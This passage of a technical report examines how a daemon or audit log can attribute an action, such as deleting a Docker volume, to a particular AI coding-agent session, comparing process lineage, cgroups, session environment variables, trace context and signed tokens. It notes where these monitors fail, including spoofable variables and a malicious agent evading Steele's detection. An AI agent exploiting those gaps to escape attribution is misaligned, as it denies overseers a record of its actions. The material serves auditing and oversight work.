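Sometimes the daemon lacks permission to read the client's parent process. *Fix UseSystemd() silently failing with ProtectProc=invisible* (CybCorv, 2026) describes a function in Microsoft's .NET that checks whether a program's parent is systemd by reading the parent's name from `/proc`. A common security setting hides other users' processes there, so the read fails and the function behaves as though systemd were not the parent. Docker usually runs as root and avoids this problem, but a daemon with its own restricted account may not. The daemon should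 record "unknown" when it can't read the parent, because "no harness found" would imply that it had checked.

A monitoring program can avoid these late lookups by recording the chain as it forms. Vigil, a tool from the Vector Institute, tracks an agent's process tree using the kernel's fork, exec and exit events. A log of such events lets an investigator rebuild the chain even after every process in it has exited.

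Even a complete chain leads only to the harness process. In a terminal, one harness process usually runs one session at a time, but the user can start a new conversation without restarting the program. To trace process 47320 to session B, an investigator therefore needs a record of which session that process was running at the time.

### What a cgroup identifies by default

Cgroups form a tree, and `/proc/PID/cgroup` shows a process's place in it as a path. A process stays in its cgroup when its parent exits, so a background command that has lost its link to the harness is still in the same group. Moving a process to another cgroup does not move its existing children.

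On an ordinary desktop, the control group is usually too broad to identify an agent session. Walsh (2014), in *We need a get_peer_cgroup syscall to get container information from calling process*, included his own path, `/user.slice/user-3267.slice/session-2.scope`. It identifies user 3267 and login session 2, which is about the same information as the audit log's login UID and session number. Some terminal programs create a group for each tab, so A and B would be in separate groups if the developer had happened to start them in different tabs.

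A container has its own cgroup, with the container's ID in the path. If each agent session ran in a separate container, a daemon outside could tell the sessions apart by their cgroups. In 2014, Red Hat developers tried to make this cgroup lookup reliable for a daemon that had to distinguish containers.

### The SO_PEERCGROUP proposal

The daemon was SSSD, which supplies Linux programs with information about user accounts. Its developers wanted it to return different lists of users to different containers. Simo Sorce, who worked on SSSD, explained that a program in a container would connect to SSSD outside the container, and that only the requesting process's cgroup would show which container that was. SSSD could then look up the rules for that container.

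SSSD could already get the client's PID from the socket and read `/proc/PID/cgroup`, but PID reuse made that lookup unreliable. In the discussion of Walsh's request, Sorce gave the example of a client that leaves its connection to a child process and exits before SSSD opens the file. Vivek Goyal, a Red Hat kernel developer, at first doubted that the PID could be reused, because the socket still holds a reference to the kernel's record of the process. After reading the code, he concluded that the kernel can free the PID while keeping the record. Iwashima later assumed that an open pidfd would prevent PID reuse, but Brauner (2025) replied in *Add getsockopt(SO_PEERCGROUPID) and fdinfo API to retreive socket's peer cgroup id* that it would not.

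Goyal (2014), in *net*, proposed a socket option, `SO_PEERCGROUP`, that would work like `SO_PEERCRED`. When a client connected, the kernel would copy the client's cgroup path onto the socket, where the daemon could read it even after the client exited. This would add work only once per connection. Network developers had rejected an earlier set of patches that would have attached the cgroup to each message, because of the overhead for programs that did not need it.

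The main dispute was about when to sample the cgroup. Goyal himself pointed out that after connecting, a client could move to another cgroup or pass its socket to a process in another container. Sorce replied with the example of two competing companies, Foo Inc and Bar LLC, whose containers share a machine. He argued that SSSD had to know that Foo's container had opened the connection, and that Foo was responsible if a program in that container then gave Foo's data to Bar.

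Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, objected much more strongly. He called `SO_PEERCRED` a disaster because a program should have to ask explicitly before its credentials are used, and writing to a socket doesn't count as asking. He preferred credentials attached to individual messages. He softened somewhat when he saw that the patch sampled the cgroup at connection time rather than at each send, but he added that a socket could outlive the cgroup of the process that created it. Sorce answered that only the cgroup at connection time could matter to SSSD.

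Sorce's answer is reasonable for access control, since whoever opens a connection can be held responsible for what passes through it. But tracing an action requires the cgroup of the process that made the request. This is the same as the connection-time cgroup when a `docker` command connects, sends one request and exits. If a program keeps a connection open and uses it for several sessions, the two can differ, and the connection-time cgroup may point to the wrong session.

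Lennart Poettering considered the option useless because he thought it was no better than combining `SO_PEERCRED` with `/proc/PID/cgroup`. He wanted the per-message version for systemd's log service. Goyal answered that his option was at least unaffected by the reuse of process numbers. Goyal was right at the time, but since 2023 a daemon has been able to use a pidfd to check that the file in `/proc` described the right process.

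Fedora closed Walsh's request in November 2015 in a bulk cleanup of old reports. Six years later, a contributor to the mailing list thread *Proxying Wayland for security* still knew of no version in the kernel. In March 2025, Mikhalitsyn proposed `SO_PEERCGROUPID`, which would return the cgroup's number from information the socket already holds. Brauner approved the patch, but another reviewer warned that a short-lived program may have a short-lived cgroup. Once that cgroup is gone, the daemon can't reliably turn the number back into a path.

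The per-message version is still on the UAPI Group's to-do list in late 2026, with systemd's log service as its intended user.

### Attributes on the peer's cgroup

A daemon that has the right process or cgroup must also know how to interpret it. Wick's *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD* describes this difficulty for sandboxed desktop applications. A service could read a file inside the sandbox of a Flatpak application. Snap, another sandboxing system, needed a completely different procedure, and Wick knew of almost no method that worked for a third, Firejail. A service would have to include code for every sandbox its users might install. A daemon that had to recognize every harness by its program name would have much the same problem.

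In October 2025, Wick's *SO_PEERPIDFD Gets More Useful* proposed a single procedure for all of them. It relies on extended attributes, small named values that a program can attach to a file or directory. Linux now lets programs attach them to cgroups, which appear in the file system as directories. systemd's developers had wanted this since at least 2011, when mezcalero's *A Plumber's Wish List for Linux* asked for it so that systemd could attach information to services, each of which has its own cgroup.

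In Wick's design, the launcher creates a cgroup for each application instance and writes the sandbox's name, the application's identifier and the instance's identifier to the cgroup's attributes. A service then takes four steps.

1. It accepts a connection.
2. It gets a pidfd for the client with `SO_PEERPIDFD`.
3. It uses the pidfd to find the client's cgroup.
4. It reads the attributes of that cgroup.

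systemd's library already has functions that find a process's cgroup from a pidfd, which Linux Plumbers Conference's *PID FDs* (2024) dates to version 253. To adapt the design to agent sessions, a launcher could create one cgroup for A and one for B and write the session identifier to an attribute of each. The Docker daemon would need no knowledge of Claude Code or Codex. It would only have to know the attribute's name, which their developers would have to agree on.

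Wick considers it an advantage that a program can update the attributes later. For tracing, this is also a risk, because a daemon that reads an attribute an hour after a request may get a value that was set after the request. The daemon should read the value before it answers and save it in the log entry for that request. If it waits until the client has exited, a recent kernel can still supply the cgroup's number through the pidfd, but removing the cgroup deletes its attributes. The launcher should therefore also log the number and the session identifier when it creates the cgroup.

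The attribute is trustworthy only if the cgroup's permissions prevent the sessions from changing it. If both sessions run as user 1000 and that user owns the cgroup's directory, processes in either session can rewrite the attribute.

The design is partly built. *Flatpak Next*, a talk by Vovk and Wick, presented systemd-appd, a service that would tell other programs who their peer is and what it may do. They had not yet written the code when OSNews' *flatpak will depend on systemd* covered the talk in May 2026. Vovk published a working draft in October. According to Phoronix's *systemd-appd Out For Review To Centralize Tracking Of User's Apps*, applications register when they start, appd checks that each runs in a systemd unit with a standard-form name, and the application's identity is attached to the cgroup. IlSoftware.it's *systemd-appd cambia il desktop Linux* described the code as still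 under review. A test version of systemd was released on 27 November, and Linux Journal's *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1* does not mention appd among its new components.

Even when finished, appd would identify applications rather than individual sessions. If the developer opened A and B in two tabs of one terminal program, appd might treat both as part of the terminal. For appd to distinguish them, each harness, or a launcher in front of it, would have to register every session as a separate instance.

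### What a per-run monitor records when the agent calls a daemon

Some monitoring tools for AI agents already create a cgroup for each run. One is Logira, whose developer, melonattacker, writes in *Show HN* that they had been using Claude Code and Codex with permission prompts turned off and had no reliable way to find out what the agents had done. The developer calls the agent's own output "the agent's story". Logira records program starts, file activity and network activity through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It saves the events on the local machine and does not block anything. According to gentic.news' *Logira* (2026), it uses cgroups to assign each event to a run, so it can tell apart the events of two agents working at the same time.

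In *PHASE3 PLAN*, a design document for a similar tool called Guardian Shell, the launcher creates a cgroup with a name such as `guardian/aider-abc123` and moves itself into it. It then registers the group with Guardian's own daemon and replaces itself with the agent through exec, so the agent and the commands it runs start inside the group. Moving an agent that is already running would be less reliable, because Linux identifies the process to move by its process ID, and UAPI Group warns that another process may have taken that ID.

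Guardian's plan assigns an event to an agent by calling the kernel function `bpf_get_current_cgroup_id()`, which returns the cgroup number of the current process. For an event caused through Docker, the current process is often the daemon. If a tool that works this way were monitoring session B, it would handle the deletion of shop_pgdata as follows.

| Event | Current process | Cgroup | In B's record? |
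|---|---|---|---|
| `docker volume rm shop_pgdata` starts | The client | B's | Yes |
| The client connects to the Docker socket | The client | B's | If the tool records Unix sockets |
| The volume's files disappear | The Docker daemon | Docker's | No |

B's record would show that the session requested the deletion, but not that the request succeeded. A's record would contain `docker compose down -v`, but not the volume's name. A monitor for the whole machine might record the deletion itself, but it would list the Docker daemon as the process responsible.

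Containers create a larger gap. If session B starts a container through Docker and a program inside it changes the developer's files, that program runs in a cgroup created on Docker's side. The monitor would record B's `docker run` command but miss the changes. Walsh's experiment with `/etc/shadow` failed in the same way, except that it relied on the login UID instead of the cgroup. *Secure your AI agents* calls the identity that Guardian Shell's cgroups provide "unspoofable", but even a cgroup that no agent can change covers only the processes inside it.

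*Lux* records more of the exchange. It runs the agent in a container and collects program starts, file and network activity, and communication between processes inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine. From these it builds a timeline with a session tag on each entry. Because the Docker daemon runs in the same virtual machine, Lux could in principle observe both ends of a connection. It would still need more than a record that two processes communicated to connect a particular request to the deletion.

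With a small change, the Docker daemon could log its peer's cgroup number with each request and result, and an investigator could then look up that number in the monitor's list of runs.

### Session identifiers in the environment

Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` for commands it runs. Codex uses `CODEX_THREAD_ID`, and Amp, another coding agent, uses `AMP_THREAD_ID`. Each variable identifies a conversation, which Codex and Amp call a thread, so the developer can match it to a transcript. With lineage or cgroups, the developer needs a separate record to find the transcript.

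In session B, the harness passes the variable to `bash`, and `bash` passes it to `docker`. The variable is not part of the HTTP request, and Docker's daemon does not normally look for it. While the client is running, root or the user running it can read its initial environment variables from `/proc/PID/environ`. That file often also contains passwords and keys, so a logging program should save only the session identifier.

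Some ordinary commands don't pass the variable on. `sudo` discards most of the caller's variables by default, so the client process started by `sudo docker volume rm shop_pgdata` would usually lack it, although the process's lineage would still lead to the harness. A command the agent runs on another computer through SSH doesn't normally get the variable. A container receives only the variables that someone passes to it.

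The variable can also remain set where it no longer applies. Suppose session A runs a command that opens a code editor. The editor may inherit A's identifier and pass it to every terminal the developer opens in it. If the developer deletes a volume by hand from one of those terminals a week later, the client process still has A's identifier. Variables that an editor sets for its own use can cause a similar error. If the developer runs Claude Code in the editor's terminal, Claude Code's commands may inherit the editor's variables, and a program that checks only those will attribute the commands to the editor.

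systemd's developers had to deal with a similar problem. When systemd starts a program and gives it open sockets, it describes them in environment variables. As Wick (2026), in *Three Little Rust Crates*, points out, the sockets also pass to any program that the first one turns into through exec. systemd therefore sets a variable, `LISTEN_PID`, with the number of the process that the sockets are for, so that another program can see that they are not meant for it.

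A session variable needs a different check, because child processes are meant to inherit it. The harness could set a second variable with its process ID and start time. A daemon would then accept the session identifier only if that harness process was still among the client's ancestors. In the editor example, session A's harness would already have exited, so the daemon would record "unknown". But if the harness were still running and had started the editor as its child, the check would pass, and the log would wrongly attribute the developer's own command to session A.

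Any process can set these variables to any value before it starts another program, so an identifier in the environment does not prove which session the program belongs to.

### Subagents, editors and moved processes

The three markers give different results when one harness process does several jobs. Many harnesses let an agent start subagents, which work on parts of the task with their own instructions and context. A subagent is often just another conversation with the model inside the same harness process, so it has no operating system process of its own. If one of session B's two subagents deletes the volume, the `docker` command has the same harness among its ancestors and is in the same cgroup, whichever subagent ran it.

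The harness can still separate the subagents, because it sets the environment for each command. It can give each subagent its own identifier in an environment variable, but if the subagents use the parent session's identifier, the trace stops at session B. A developer can check which identifier they use by asking the main agent and a subagent to print the variable.

An editor that runs several sessions through one background process presents the same problem one level up, because every command descends from that process and shares its cgroup. The session variable identifies the right session if the harness sets it separately for each command, but not if the editor sets it once at startup, since all the sessions then have the same value.

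Lineage works better than environment variables when one agent starts another through the command line. Suppose Claude Code runs `codex` as a command, and Codex deletes the volume. The `docker` process may then have both `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` and `CODEX_THREAD_ID` in its environment. Both values are correct, but they don't show which agent started the other. The chain of parent processes does, because Codex is a closer ancestor of `docker` than Claude Code is. If Claude Code starts another copy of itself, the inner copy's commands have only the inner copy's identifier in their environment, but their chain of parents still includes both Claude Code processes.

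A cgroup can represent this nesting only if the launcher creates a new group for the inner agent inside the outer agent's group. Otherwise, both agents remain in the outer group, and a monitor with one cgroup per run would correctly attribute the deletion to the Claude Code run but omit Codex.

A developer or an agent might use `systemd-run` to limit a build's memory, and its effect on the markers depends on the `--scope` option. With `--scope`, `systemd-run` moves itself into a new cgroup and runs the command there, so the command keeps its lineage and variables. Without it, `systemd-run` has systemd start the command as a service. Because systemd is itself a daemon, the new process loses all three markers. It is a child of systemd, runs in another cgroup and lacks the session's variables.

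| Case | Lineage | One cgroup per run | Session variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subagents in one process | Same harness | Same group | Differs if each has its own identifier |
| Two sessions in one editor process | Same process | Same group | Differs if set for each command |
| Claude Code starts Codex | Both, in order | Outer run, unless Codex gets its own group | Both, without the order |
| A harness starts a copy of itself | Both, in order | Outer run, unless the copy gets its own group | Inner session only |
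| `systemd-run --scope` | Kept | Changed | Kept |
| `systemd-run` as a service | Leads to systemd | Changed | Lost |

### Which marker identifies what

Lineage identifies the harness process, and a cgroup created by a launcher identifies one launch of the harness. Either one identifies the agent session if the harness process handles only that session. If the process handles several sessions, then of the three markers, only a variable that the harness sets for each command can identify the session without another record. Only that variable can identify a subagent directly, and only if the harness gives the subagent an identifier.

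A harness could make lineage more precise by saving the process number and start time of each command it starts, along with the tool call's identifier. In session B, it would record which tool call, from which subagent, started `bash` as process 48226. If the daemon logged the client's chain of parent processes, 48226 would appear in it, and the developer could find the tool call. This works even though both subagents share a harness process, but not if they also share one long-running shell.

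Recording more than one marker helps expose mistakes. If process 48230 has B's session identifier and its lineage leads to the harness that was running B, the developer has good reason to connect the process to B. If the identifier is A's but the lineage leads to B's harness, one of the markers may be stale, or A may have started B. A log with only the identifier would record A with no sign of the conflict. With both markers logged, the developer can keep both sessions as candidates and check whether A's transcript contains a command that started B.

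## Session identifiers and tokens carried in the request

Once the `docker` command has exited, the daemon can no longer read the command's parent process or environment variables. But the daemon receives a session identifier or token in the request along with the instruction to delete the volume, so it can save both in one log entry. A proxy in front of the Docker socket replaces the client's peer credentials with its own but usually forwards the HTTP headers unchanged, so a value in a header can still reach the daemon.

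What the log entry proves depends on who created the value and how much of it the daemon can check.

| In the request | Who creates it | What the daemon can verify | What its log then proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as a session identifier in a header | The client | Only the format | A client sent this value |
| Trace context | The programs taking part in the operation | Only the format | The request belongs with other records that have the same trace ID, if every program passed the ID on correctly |
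| Bearer token issued to session B | An issuer that the daemon trusts | The issuer's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient | Someone holding B's token sent the request |
| Token bound to a key or program | The same kind of issuer | The same, and that the sender has the key or is the program | The holder of the key, or that program, sent the request |

### Labels

Most HTTP clients already send a `User-Agent` header containing the program's name and version. The `docker` command can also send extra headers that a user lists in its configuration file, so a harness could give each session its own configuration and have session B's commands send `X-Agent-Session: B`. Docker's debug log would omit that header, but an authorization plugin receives the request's headers and could log them.

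The daemon cannot check the value. Amazon relies on a similar label in its online shop, where its terms require AI agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in their HTTP requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports that Meta's shopping agent, Muse, does not send this text, and compares the requirement to asking visitors for their names at an unmonitored door.

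A developer looking for a lost database has an easier problem than Amazon because the harness is unlikely to write a false label deliberately. Stale and copied values are more likely, as with session variables. A log should therefore mark the value as supplied by the client and unverified, and record the client's PID with it.

### A trace context from Claude Code to the Docker daemon

Engineers use distributed tracing to follow one operation through several programs. Each program records its part of the work as a span, with a start and an end time, and all the spans of one operation have the same trace ID. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardized the text with which one program passes this information to the next. With made-up numbers, it looks like this:

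`00-9f3c0a7b5e21d84466b0c1de7a92f358-3e81c5f09a6d2b47-01`

The parts are a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the sender's current span, and a set of flags, one of which indicates whether the sender may have recorded the trace. None of them identifies a user or an agent session.

If session B runs in Claude Code, the trace ID has to travel through five steps to reach the daemon's log.

1. Claude Code starts a span for the tool call that will run `docker volume rm shop_pgdata`.
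2. It puts the trace context in an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, which `bash` and then `docker` inherit.
3. The `docker` command reads the variable and sends the context to the daemon in a `traceparent` header.
4. The daemon reads the header and gives its own span the same trace ID.
5. The daemon logs the trace ID with the request and its result.

Claude Code carries out steps 1 and 2 if the user has turned on tracing, which is a beta feature and off by default, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. Bash and PowerShell commands then inherit `TRACEPARENT`. If the user sends Claude Code's model requests through a custom proxy address, Claude Code doesn't set the variable unless `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT` is enabled.

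`TRACEPARENT` is more precise than the session variable because its value is specific to one tool call. Two subagents in the same harness process may share a session identifier, but their tool calls have different spans. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a subagent's spans nest under the tool call that started it, so the trace shows which agent ran the command. The trace can also record the order in which agents started one another. If Claude Code runs a second copy of itself with `claude -p`, the inner copy reads the variable and continues the outer trace, but it needs its own export settings because Claude Code does not pass variables beginning with `OTEL_` to its commands. Interactive sessions ignore an inherited trace context to avoid joining an unrelated trace.

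Step 3 is the doubtful one. According to Docker's documentation, the `docker` command can send metrics about its own invocations through OpenTelemetry, the most widely used open standard for telemetry, if the user sets an endpoint variable. These metrics do not put a trace ID on the request to the daemon. The daemon has better support for tracing. It can export traces of the requests it handles if an administrator starts it with the address of a collector, the program that receives telemetry, and its server code can read the `traceparent` header. BuildKit, the part of Docker that builds images, has for some years included client code that reads `TRACEPARENT` from the environment, so an image build is more likely to join the agent's trace than a volume deletion is.

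A developer can test an installation by setting `TRACEPARENT` to a known value, running `docker volume ls`, and searching the daemon's exported spans for the trace ID. If `docker` drops the context, the daemon starts a new trace.

| Record | Every program passes the context on | `docker` drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's span for the tool call | 9f3c… | 9f3c… |
| Header of the DELETE request | 9f3c… | None |
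| Daemon's span for the request | 9f3c… | 51d0…, newly generated |

In the right-hand column, both programs produce complete, correct traces and neither reports an error, but no record contains both trace IDs. The developer can connect the traces only by their times. `sudo` can cause the same problem by discarding the variable before `docker` starts.

Even an unbroken chain leads only to a trace ID. To identify session B, the developer also needs Claude Code's spans, which have a `session.id` attribute by default. Claude Code exports spans every five seconds and loses any it hasn't exported if someone kills the process. It also drops them without showing an error if the collector is unreachable. The spans omit the details of the command unless the user opts to include them. If a company serves many customers from one application built on Claude Code, the identity attributes describe the application's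 own credential, so the application has to add each customer's identity itself.

Another weakness of traces as evidence is that many systems keep only a sample. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) notes that Dapper, the Google system that shaped modern tracing, kept one trace in 1,024. A sample that small is enough to find a recurring delay, but it will almost certainly miss a single deletion. A daemon should write the trace ID to its ordinary log for every request, whether or not it keeps the trace, so that investigators can trace its actions back to a session.

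Kovrr, which sells software for supervising AI agents, also compared the telemetry of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Cowork on the same task. Four of the five recorded the shell command and its output. But the identifiers that could link these records to other logs differed between vendors, and the share of attributes with standard names ranged from 5 to 100 percent. Such records also describe what the agent attempted, not what changed as a result.

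An agent can export telemetry without giving its commands a trace context, so Kovrr's test does not establish that Codex, Gemini CLI or Copilot CLI set `TRACEPARENT`. According to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, Docker's own harness, Docker Agent, passes on a W3C trace context when the user starts it with `--otel`. The document describes tracing for model calls, tool calls and handoffs to subagents. A test like the one above is needed to find out whether the context also reaches shell commands.

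Claude Code can also send the trace context directly, in its HTTP requests to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In the 2025 versions of the MCP specification, a server may assign an `Mcp-Session-Id` when a client connects over HTTP, and the client returns it with later requests. This identifies one client's exchange with one server, not the whole agent session, so an agent session that uses three servers can have three of them. Servers must not treat the identifier as authentication. Zuplo's *AWS IAM (SigV4) authentication for MCP servers* follows a newer version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026. The protocol's maintainers had already announced that they wanted to move away from sessions at this level, so a log should not depend on servers still issuing the identifier.

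### Tokens issued to one session

A session token differs from a label in that someone other than the client vouches for it. A common format is the JSON Web Token, a signed set of named values called claims. A launcher could obtain a separate token for each session, each with its own identifier, and record which session got which. The receiver checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for it, then logs the token's identifier. It should not log the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token.

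The Docker daemon does not require a token on its local socket, so session tokens would need an authorization plugin or a proxy to check them. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, already has the audit log fields needed to link a request to a token. Its API server issues tokens for service accounts, which are accounts for software, and each token contains a unique identifier in a claim called `jti`. The server includes this identifier in the audit record for issuing the token and in the record of each request made with it. This feature has been stable since Kubernetes 1.32.

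Suppose a launcher requests separate tokens for sessions A and B under one service account, and one of the sessions deletes a storage volume in Kubernetes. The audit log could distinguish the two sessions as follows (the identifiers are invented).

| Field in the audit record | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| User name | `system:serviceaccount:dev:coding-agent` | `system:serviceaccount:dev:coding-agent` |
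| `authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id` | `JTI=6e1d…` | `JTI=b40a…` |

Kubernetes still has no field for the agent session, so the developer needs the launcher's list to match `b40a…` to B. Kubernetes can also tie a token to a pod, its unit for running containers, so that the token stops working after the pod is deleted. Such a "bound" token is still a bearer token, meaning any program with a copy can use it while it is valid.

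OAuth, the standard through which people let one program act for them at another service, can put the user and the agent in the same token. A harness that simply uses the developer's own OAuth token appears in every log as the developer. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, recommends an extension from 2020 called token exchange, or RFC 8693. A program presents the user's token to an authorization server, which may also require one that identifies the program itself, and receives a new token. The `sub` claim in the new token names the user who delegated the task, and the `act` claim names the actor. For session B, the two claims could be:

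`"sub": "user-1000", "act": {"sub": "session-B"}`

If session B hands the work to a subagent with its own identity, the issuer can nest one `act` claim inside another. The outer claim names the current actor, the subagent, and the inner one names session B. RFC 8693 treats inner claims as history that services must not use to decide whether to allow a request, but that history is useful for reconstructing a deletion.

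However, the standard lets the issuer decide what the actor's name refers to. If the issuer writes `claude-code` for every session, the token distinguishes the agent from the developer but not session A from session B. The meaning of `sub` can also vary. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes adding an `audit` claim with a trace ID, the preceding event and the chain of delegation. Its text makes a human user the `sub` of any token for a run, but in its sample token the `sub` is `agent-42` and the user appears only in the delegation chain. The paper describes the sample's names as placeholders, but a service that logged only `sub` would record a person if tokens followed the text and an agent if they followed the sample.

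### Tokens bound to a key

A receiver can rule out simple copying by requiring the client to prove that it has a private key. The token contains a reference to the matching public key, and the client signs something with the private key when it makes a request. Kühlewind and Birkholz want every agent to have a short-lived credential bound in this way to a key that its own process generates and keeps.

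Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long required signed requests to its cloud services. Zuplo explains that the client signs each request with a secret key, and that the signature covers a hash of the request's body. AWS recomputes the signature, so a log entry proves that a holder of the key sent this particular request. The signature identifies an AWS role, an account that programs can assume, so sessions A and B would look alike if they used the same role. Zuplo also notes that MCP clients cannot create these signatures themselves and need a local proxy from AWS. If both sessions use one proxy, its signature cannot distinguish them.

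In late 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives different identities to agents under the same role. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent, and its audit log can then attribute actions to the individual workload (one running piece of software). The evidence comes from outside the agent, which is an advantage over an environment variable. But the preview covers two AWS cloud services that run software, not a harness on a laptop, and a workload that handles several sessions would still have one identity.

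### Steele's design for agents on a laptop

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) covers agents that run on an engineer's laptop. Aidan Steele, who writes about AWS, wanted a company's audit log to show whether the engineer or an agent had caused an event, such as the deletion of a storage bucket, and in which agent thread. He published the six-step design with a demonstration program on 1 December 2026.

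1. An agent runs an `aws` command, which starts Steele's program to obtain credentials.
2. Steele's program inherits the harness's environment variables and looks for the session identifiers that Amp, Claude Code and Codex set there.
3. It sends what it found to an identity provider, a server that vouches for users, along with proof that the report comes from Steele's program.
4. The identity provider checks the proof and issues a signed token with claims about the user, the agent and the agent session.
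5. AWS accepts the token in exchange for temporary credentials and associates the claims with them.
6. The `aws` command uses the credentials, and AWS writes the claims to CloudTrail, its audit log.

The last two steps rely on an AWS feature, enhanced trusted identity propagation, that was only weeks old. An earlier form recorded the user in an `OnBehalfOf` element, according to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*. That element alone would identify the engineer but not the agent session, much like the login UID that Red Hat's Docker logged.

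Steele's sample record comes from a harmless request, `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns the caller's identity. Different kinds of evidence support the record's most useful fields.

| Field in CloudTrail | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `eventName`, `eventTime` | GetCallerIdentity, 11:22:45 | AWS, which handled the request |
| `subject` under `onBehalfOf` | aidan | The identity provider's signed token |
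| `agent` | amp | Steele's program, through the signed token |
| `agent_session` | T-01a23088-… | The same |
| `device_serial` | J67WRH06T2 | The signed token |
| `agent_evidence` | env | The signed token; it means that the agent details came from the environment |
| `userAgent` | aws-cli/2.42.7 … | A label from the `aws` command |

Kovrr ranks CloudTrail above an agent's own telemetry because AWS, not the caller, writes the record, and because the record includes the outcome of the request. In Steele's record, this reasoning applies to `eventName` but not to `agent_session`, because AWS can confirm that the identity provider signed the session identifier, but the identifier originated in a variable on the laptop. CloudTrail also leaves out operations on individual stored objects by default, so an administrator may find the deletion of a bucket but not the deletion of one file in it.

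### What App Attest proves

A server normally can't tell whether a report about a laptop came from the intended program or an altered copy. Steele relies on App Attest, which Apple added to the Mac in macOS 27. He says an application uses it to create a statement that a server can cryptographically verify came from an untampered copy. In Steele's case, the identity provider can verify that his genuine program reported `agent_session` T-01a23088-….

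App Attest does not show that the report is true, because it covers the program's code, whereas the session identifier comes from the program's environment, which other programs set. For example, an editor that session A opened may keep A's identifier in its terminals. If the developer runs an `aws` command by hand in one of them, Steele's program correctly reads A's identifier and App Attest confirms that the program is genuine, but CloudTrail still attributes the developer's action to A. If the variable is missing when an agent runs a command, the program finds no agent and the record looks like the work of a person. If Claude Code has started Codex, the program may find two session variables and have to choose which one to report.

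The `agent_evidence` field is useful because it records how a program identified the session. If the value is `env`, the session was identified from the environment, so an investigator can treat it as a claim and look for confirmation in the transcript. Another program might examine the process lineage and record that as its evidence instead.

The demonstration protects other parts of the path with keys in the Mac's Secure Enclave, hardware that stores private keys. Steele's program uses one key, which other applications cannot use, to authenticate its connection to the identity provider, and another to encrypt the credentials it saves on disk. The encryption also covers the role and the result of the agent detection, so the program can't decrypt saved credentials if it supplies a different result. If that result includes the session identifier, credentials saved for session A will not open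 for session B. This reduces one source of wrong names, because credentials that outlive session A would otherwise carry its identifier into later work.

Steele calls the detection best-effort and acknowledges that a malicious agent could evade it. He regards engineers' laptops as semi-trusted and intends the design to improve operations, not to lock things down. The code is a simple demonstration, written entirely by AI, that he has not reviewed closely. These limits are a problem for another of his suggestions, a policy that lets a person read certain files but refuses an agent acting for that person. Such a policy would treat a missing agent marker as proof of a human, which the design does not provide. The design works much better for finding out which thread removed a bucket in ordinary use, because harnesses set these variables openly.

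### Software, instance or session

Steele's program can name a session because Amp, Claude Code and Codex each publish a session identifier. Internet standards have no agreed equivalent. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of online meetings held in September and October 2026 by the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The meetings were about whether OAuth's old assumptions still suit software that acts with little human involvement.

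In November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco, the group met with WIMSE, a working group on identities for running software. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that they discussed what an OAuth client identifier refers to. OAuth has not always distinguished between a piece of software and one instance of it. In her example, an agent creates a subagent, and it is unclear what a service dealing with the subagent needs to know. She does not report a decision.

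*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft from the OAuth group, uses a web address as the client identifier, and the authorization server can fetch information about the software from that address. This is an alternative to dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself at each server and receives a new identifier. Parecki (2026) objects to dynamic registration in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* because anyone can register anything and the server cannot detect impersonation.

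The new method gives better evidence of which software is calling, but it no longer distinguishes between separate registrations of the same software. Stytch's *Frequently asked questions*, from a company that provides login services, gives the example of 100 separately registered ChatGPT clients that should become one. That makes sense when a server has to decide whether to trust ChatGPT. For tracing, however, the 100 registrations could have narrowed the search, although none of them had to correspond to an agent session. Parecki also lists desktop applications among the cases that the new method does not solve, and a coding agent on a developer's machine has much in common with a desktop application.

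| Identifier | What it usually distinguishes | Could it separate A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address as OAuth client identifier | One piece of software from another | No, if both use Claude Code |
| Dynamically registered client identifier | One registration from another | Only if each session registered separately |
| AWS workload identity | One running workload from another | Only if each session has its own workload |
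| `act` claim in RFC 8693 | Whatever the issuer chose to name | Yes, if the issuer names sessions |
| `agent_session` in Steele's design | One agent thread from another | Yes, if the variable is correct |

A separate session in San Francisco concerned AUDIT, a proposed working group on tracing actions and delegation among agents. An earlier request for a meeting failed in July, according to the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The IETF's November agenda allowed no presentations of draft solutions and reserved half an hour to debate the group's scope and charter. Kühlewind and Birkholz had published their architecture as an individual proposal, which no working group had adopted. They consider W3C trace context a possible basis but say it would need additional fields for identity, delegation and authorization.

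Their design also has to handle services that don't use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal on the WIMSE mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or a service's own session tokens. A request to a local Docker socket carries no credential, so the daemon would have nothing to add to the chain.

### The privacy objection

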